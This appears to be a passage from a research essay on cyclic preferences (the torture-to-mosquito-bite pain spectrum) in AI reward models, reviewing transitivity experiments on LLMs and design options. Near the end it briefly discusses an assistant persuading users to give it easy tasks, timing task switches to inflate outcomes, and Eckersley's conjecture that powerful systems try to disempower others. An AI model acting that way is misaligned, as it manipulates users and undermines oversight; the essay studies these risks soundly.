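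| Yu and colleagues | An answer in a circular group | 68% (Qwen2.5-Max) | Nearly 100% |

By every one of these measures, current models are far more transitive than chance, and most of them still produce some cycles.

### Reasoning models and real trades

Most of these results come from models that answered without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off because they needed the probability of the first word, and they had to leave out Claude because Anthropic doesn't release those probabilities. They leave open whether deliberation would make the choices more transitive. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity more often as a judge when it reasoned step by step, but Tak and colleagues found that reasoning brought models closer to expected utility. Chawla and colleagues let OLMo 3 7B reason before each answer, and it broke their strong rule by a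 wider margin than any other model on jokes, car dilemmas and city populations. That model is small, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest reasoning models of late 2026.

These experiments also don't involve trading. A model states which of two things it prefers, and its answer doesn't carry over to the next question. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) comes closer. It describes a problem with several resources, asks a model which of two units it prefers, counts the cycles in its preferences, and then asks whether it wants to change them to remove a cycle. But the model never holds a resource or pays to swap it.

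There seem to be no published experiments that offer a model a real chain of trades. They would be easy to run. A researcher could give an agent an item and a budget, offer it swaps around a known cycle in its preferences for a small fee each, and record when it stops. One version could announce all the offers in advance, as in the Upfront Money Pump, and another could reveal them one at a time. Without such tests, we can't tell how often a cycle in a model's answers would lead it to lose money.

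### Why random triples miss the spectrum cases

A judge could agree completely with Rachels and still have a cycle rate below 1%. Suppose the judge thinks that each of Rachels's 26 pains, A to Z, is better than every later one, except that the very mild Z is better than the agonising A. Of the 2,600 possible triples, only the 24 that contain both A and Z form a cycle. So even on a test that used only these 26 pains, the judge's cycle rate would be 0.9%.

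A broad test would be far less likely to find a cycle. If the 26 pains were mixed into a set of 500 outcomes, a random triple would hit one of the 24 cycles about once in 860,000 draws. The outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used are also mostly very different from one another, such as a kayak and an asteroid striking the Earth. Triples of that kind are easy to rank and contain no series of small steps.

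The same paper does include series of quantities, such as different amounts of well-being for different people. But the researchers fit a smooth curve to each series and leave out any series that the curve fits badly. Because each curve gives every amount a single score, this part couldn't have revealed circular preferences.

The closest thing to a spectrum test uses series of gambles in which neighbouring gambles differ only slightly, as neighbouring pains do. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five series of five gambles, some of them from Tversky's experiments with people. In one series, the first gamble pays $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24. Each later gamble pays 25 cents less and adds 1 in 24 to the chance, until the last pays $4.00 with a chance of 11 in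 24.

The researchers divided the models' 60,000 choices into 300 combinations of model, series and the way the prompt displayed the numbers. For each combination, they tested separately whether the majority choices fit a single ranking and whether the choices fit a mixture of rankings. Eleven of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, seven of them for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Only one of the 11 was a test of the majority choices.

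This is weak evidence that models avoid spectrum cycles. The researchers pooled the two orders of each pair, so a model that always chose whichever gamble came first would choose each gamble exactly half the time and satisfy both conditions without comparing the gambles. Four steps may also be too few, since the whole series covers only a dollar.

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) asked models to trade points in a game against pains ranging from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". The results show how intense a pain has to be before a model gives up points to avoid it. But the models didn't have to compare one pain with another or trade intensity against duration, so the results can't show whether a model accepts both the small steps and the verdict about the extremes.

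Nobody seems to have run that test, though it needs only 26 comparisons, 25 between neighbours and one between A and Z. Researchers would have to repeat each comparison in both orders and in several wordings, and report the individual answers as well as the averages. They should also invent new series, because a model trained on text about Rachels and Temkin may reproduce a philosopher's answer to the original puzzle. Rachels's nine headaches would be a good template.

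## What should a designer do when the judgements form a cycle?

Suppose developers are building a medical assistant that compares treatments by the pain they cause. They ask raters about 21 pains, numbered 0 to 20. Pain 0 is two years of torture, and each later pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts several times longer. Pain 20 is one extra mosquito bite a month throughout an enormously long life. The raters judge each pain better than the next, but they judge pain 20 better than pain 0. Every rater holds all 21 verdicts, even after reflection, and is equally confident of each. Raters mistakenly contradict their own verdict in one answer out of ten, so every verdict gets 90% of the answers.

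### Fitting scores to the spectrum

The developers could train an ordinary reward model and accept whatever ranking comes out. With three options, uneven sampling was enough to change the ranking. Here it decides whether torture is better than mosquito bites. Suppose the raters compare each neighbouring pair 100 times:

| Comparisons of torture with bites | Torture's score minus the bites' score | Model's probability that the bites are better |
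|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | almost 0% |
| 50 | 1.78 | 14% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 | −0.82 | 69% |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. If they compare torture with the mosquito bites less often than they compare each pair of neighbouring pains, torture gets the highest score. If they make that comparison more often, the bites get the highest score, and if they compare every pair equally often, all 21 pains get the same score. The first row may be the most realistic, since few developers would think to ask whether torture is better than a mosquito bite.

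Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why this happens. They prove that Bradley-Terry training minimises an average of the model's errors on the pairs, weighted by how often raters compared each pair. The errors can all be zero only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every loop, a test given in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026). Here each of the 21 verdicts has odds of 9 to 1, whose logarithm is 2.2, so the logarithms add up to 46. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever an exact fit is impossible, the best scores depend on how developers sample the responses. Equal sampling makes torture and mosquito bites equally good, so it is no more neutral than the other options.

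In the last row, the model keeps the verdict about the two ends by reversing all 20 steps. It always ranks a milder pain above a sharper one, however much longer the milder one lasts. Most people who keep the verdict about the ends would rather give up one step, or a few. The model does that only if the raters happened to see some steps less often than others. Suppose they compare pain 7 with pain 8 only 40 times, and every other pair, including the two ends, 100 times. The model then keeps the other 20 verdicts and gives this one a probability of 2%, although 90% of the answers support it. Pain 8 comes out best of all 21 and pain 7 worst, though they are neighbours. When the verdicts all have the same support, the model always reverses the one about the pair that raters saw least often.

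### What each view of value recommends

If betterness is transitive, at least one of the 21 verdicts is false, and someone has to decide which. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, would doubt the steps first. The verdict about the ends compares just two things, which differ starkly, whereas the claim about the steps fails if any one of 20 verdicts is false. If each of those had an independent 97% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 were true would be only 54%. Huemer would reject the verdict about the ends instead, so a designer who picks either answer takes a side in an open dispute. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers similar cycles among principles about future populations, and thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one answer into an AI system when there is so little agreement.

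A designer who doesn't know which verdict is false can still calculate how much doubt the cycle requires. Eckersley proves that if *n* principles form a cycle, at least one must have a probability of at least 1/*n* of being violated. With 21 verdicts, that is 4.8%. A designer who is certain that betterness is transitive can therefore be 95% sure of each verdict in the spectrum, but not 96% sure of each.

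If betterness is intransitive, all 21 verdicts may be true, in which case any set of scores will get at least one of them wrong. The developers should then store the verdicts pair by pair, for instance in a general preference model. The hybrid model of Huang and colleagues adjusts the weight of its cyclic part to the prompt, so in principle it could keep a cycle in questions about pain and ignore one in questions about city populations. But even an accurate record of the cycle doesn't tell the assistant which treatment to recommend, because for every pain there is a better one. The developers still need a rule for choosing. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are several possible answers to which option in a spectrum is best overall, and that they don't depend on whether "better" is transitive.

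If betterness is incomplete, the designer should leave some pairs unranked. One gap isn't enough, as Handfield noted and as Eckersley proves for AI objectives in general. Suppose the designer removes the rankings of pain 7 against 8 and of pain 13 against 14. The remaining verdicts form two chains:

- pains 14 to 20, followed by pains 0 to 7
- pains 8 to 13

Only pains 8 and 14 now have nothing better than them, and a menu of two is a great improvement on a menu of 21. But no pain in one chain can be ranked against any pain in the other, because transitivity would then close one of the gaps. That leaves 90 of the 210 pairs unranked, including torture and pain 13.

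The designer can reduce the number of unranked pairs by moving the gaps closer together. If only pain 8 lies between them, 20 pairs are unranked. But then pain 9 is better than pain 7, although it is only two steps milder and lasts many times longer. The fewer pairs the designer leaves unranked, the closer the ranking comes to the sharp threshold that makes giving up a single step so hard to believe.

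### Whoever orders the comparisons picks the winner

Suppose Temkin's car buyer compares two of three cars, then compares the winner with the third, and the cars form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each car beats only one of the others, so the winner of the first comparison always loses to the third car. A dealer who knows the buyer's preferences can therefore sell any of the three by showing it last.

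The same thing happens with the 21 pains. Suppose the assistant compares the mosquito bites with pain 19, then compares whichever it judges better with pain 18, and so on down to pain 0, the torture. Each new pain is slightly sharper but much shorter than the one it is compared with, so the assistant judges it better. The assistant ends up choosing torture without ever comparing it with the bites. If the bites come last instead of first, the assistant compares them with torture in the final step and chooses the bites.

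An assistant that writes several drafts and keeps the better one each time runs this kind of knockout. Storing the verdicts in a general preference model therefore moves the arbitrary influence on the result from the sampling of the training data to the order of the comparisons. An easy precaution is to compare the winner with every option it hasn't yet been compared with, which takes at most 19 more comparisons here. This would reveal that the bites beat torture, though it wouldn't show what to choose instead.

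### The options and their costs

| Option | Result for the 21 pains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a score | The verdict with the fewest comparisons gives way | Nobody has chosen the ranking |
| Drop the least certain verdict | One verdict goes | The raters are equally sure of all 21 |
| Leave pairs unranked and ask a person | At least 20 pairs need an answer | Delay, and the person may repeat the cycle |
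| Choose from the whole menu by a stated rule | The rule picks one pain | The rule needs a defence of its own |
| Randomise | Each pain has a 1 in 21 chance | Torture is one of the prizes |
| Keep the cycle and commit to a plan | The assistant settles on one pain | It refuses swaps that it judges better |

Developers already combine the first two options. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a reward model with the help of comparisons that people had carefully checked, then used it to sort tens of millions of public comparisons. They kept comparisons whose labels matched the model's confident predictions and sent doubtful ones for further automatic checks. They kept about 26 million of 40 million comparisons in the end. The best Bradley-Terry model trained on this data beat every other open reward model of the time on seven benchmarks.

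That is good evidence that many labels contradicting a trusted model are mistakes. But such a filter can't distinguish a mistake from part of a stable cycle. If the trusted model had been trained on few comparisons of the two ends, it would treat "mosquito bites are better than torture" as a suspicious label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues caution that not every discarded comparison is wrong, and that their fixed guidelines for raters may miss minority preferences.

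Eckersley suggests that a system should act when one option is more likely to be best than the runner-up by some set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. When the assistant asks, it should show the person all the options together and point out the conflict, because a supervisor who sees one pair at a time will probably agree with the raters on each pair and reproduce the cycle. In a medical case, that person should usually be the patient, who will have to bear the pain and may care about something the raters never considered.

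Sometimes nobody can answer in time. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) points out that standard decision theory gives no advice to an agent who can't rank the options. The economist Michael Mandler has studied a rule called status quo maintenance, under which an agent keeps what it has unless the alternative is strictly better. With the wider gaps above, this stops the assistant from moving a patient from pain 14 to pain 13, which is unranked against 14, and then to pain 15, which is unranked against 13 but worse than 14. The drawback is that the result depends on where the patient starts. If the assistant offers one improvement at a time, a patient who begins with torture ends at pain 14, while one who begins with pain 10 ends at pain 8.

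A rule for the whole menu can have the same drawback, because its choice can depend on where the assistant starts. Carlson proposed such a rule for a puzzle about a person who can turn up a dial that delivers electric shocks. The rule chooses the latest setting that is preferred to every earlier one. Suppose the assistant starts at the mosquito bites and works towards torture. If the raters prefer pains 12 through 19 to the bites, but prefer the bites to anything sharper, the rule can't choose a pain sharper than pain 12. If the assistant starts at torture, the rule chooses torture, because no later pain is better than the one just before it. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* objects that nothing seems to justify a particular starting point except that the agent is already there. A designer could start from the mildest pain and defend that choice openly, which is at least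 better than letting the sampling decide.

The raters could also say how much better one pain is than another, not only which is better. Torture is vastly worse than the bites, whereas the bites may be only slightly worse than pain 19. A rule that picks the option that loses by the least would then avoid torture. This rule needs information that ordinary comparison data doesn't contain, and it assumes that people can judge such amounts reliably.

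Randomising is much harder to defend here than in a vote. If the 21 verdicts are equally strong and the other pairs are tied, the maximal lottery selects each pain with equal probability, so a patient has a 1 in 21 chance of two years of torture. Handfield calls choosing at random from such a spectrum absurd, and uses this as an argument against the view that every pain in it is worse than some other.

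A resolute assistant, which commits to a plan and sticks to it, avoids cycling through the options, but it needs one of the other rules to choose the plan. Once it has settled on pain 12, it must also tell the patient that pain 11 is better while declining to recommend it.

### Is expected utility the right standard for AI?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers should stop treating expected utility maximisation as the norm for rational systems. Fitting a single score looks natural to anyone who accepts that norm. The paper relies partly on Thornley's defence of gaps in preferences and on Bales's doubts about the benefits of coherence.

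Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for leaving some options unranked, on grounds of faithfulness and safety. People often can't rank two careers or two ways of organising society, and a system that ranks them anyway may steer people towards one before they have made up their minds. A system with one utility function for everything may also try to influence which tasks it gets. For example, an assistant that tries to maximise its total reward across tasks has a reason to persuade users to give it easy ones, even if its reward function changes correctly from one task to the next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system a complete ranking of outcomes within any fixed sequence of tasks, but no ranking between outcomes that belong to different sequences. They admit that it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

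In place of completeness, they accept the standard that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could fill in the gaps and get a consistent ranking. That standard still rules out cycles. The pain spectrum fails it with all 21 verdicts, because adding rankings can't remove an existing cycle, but passes once it has two gaps in the right places.

The post *Why Not Subagents?* answers the defence of gaps with an example in which two people share a pizza and each can veto any swap. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both, so the pair has no joint ranking of anchovy against either of the other toppings. Suppose John agrees to sometimes allow a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to sometimes allow one from anchovy to pepperoni. They can set the two probabilities so that they get anchovy as often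 as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which makes both better off. An agent with similar gaps could gain by filling them in the same way.

The argument depends on reasonable expectations about which swaps will come up, and the post acknowledges that it may fail if John and David have different beliefs about this. It gives good reason to expect that an agent able to change its own preferences may not keep the gaps in them, but it is a poor reason for designers to fill those gaps, because the agent would choose its ranking to suit the trades it expects. A medical assistant built this way might rank torture against pain 13 according to which treatments were likely to become available.

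The safety argument has a similar weakness. Suppose an assistant can't rank staying on a task against moving to another, and moves half the time. Tasks go well 90% of the time, so it finishes 45% of tasks well and 5% badly. If it can influence when it moves, it could arrange to move whenever a task is going badly, and 44% of the time when a task is going well. It would still move half the time, but it would finish half of all tasks well and none badly. So even an assistant with no preference between staying and moving can have a reason to interfere with when it moves.

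Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that expected utility theory doesn't explain which preferences are worth having. They would align an assistant with the standards of its role, which the people affected should agree on, rather than with a ranking fitted to those people's preferences. This proposal is more useful for the pain spectrum than their case for gaps. The developers can ask what a good medical adviser would do when the evidence conflicts. Telling the patient about the conflict is a better answer than any of the four rows in the table of scores.

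### Which mistake is worse?

If value has no order and a designer forces one on it, the resulting assistant may prefer torture to mosquito bites for every patient, and its scores wouldn't show that the raters disagreed. Even if the judgements had no cycles, the order could still be wrong. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that raters who aren't paying full attention may fall back on habits, such as preferring concise answers or familiar formats. Scores can represent these habits perfectly, even though the raters would value other things on reflection.

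Eckersley sees a greater danger. He conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems with open-ended objectives and no uncertainty about them will almost always try to disempower others, whereas systems with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. This conjecture is more about certainty than about transitivity, since a system can be sure that some transitive ranking is correct but very unsure which one.

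If value does have an order, permitting a cycle can do just as much harm when the system acts on one pair at a time. An assistant advising a patient with mosquito bites could recommend pain 19 instead, then pain 18, and so on through 20 apparent improvements until the patient ends up with two years of torture. If the bites really are better than torture, at least one of those recommendations would rest on a false judgement, and the patient would have suffered for it.

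Wrongly keeping a cycle in the records is easier to correct than wrongly removing one, because developers can compute scores from stored comparisons at any time but can't recover the comparisons from the scores. Keeping the cycle is therefore the less serious mistake, provided that the assistant doesn't act on it pair by pair. Where little is at stake, as with three replies that would all serve the patient well, the developers can fit a score and lose almost nothing. Where the cycle includes torture, they should find out that it exists before they fit a reward model, whose averaging would hide it.
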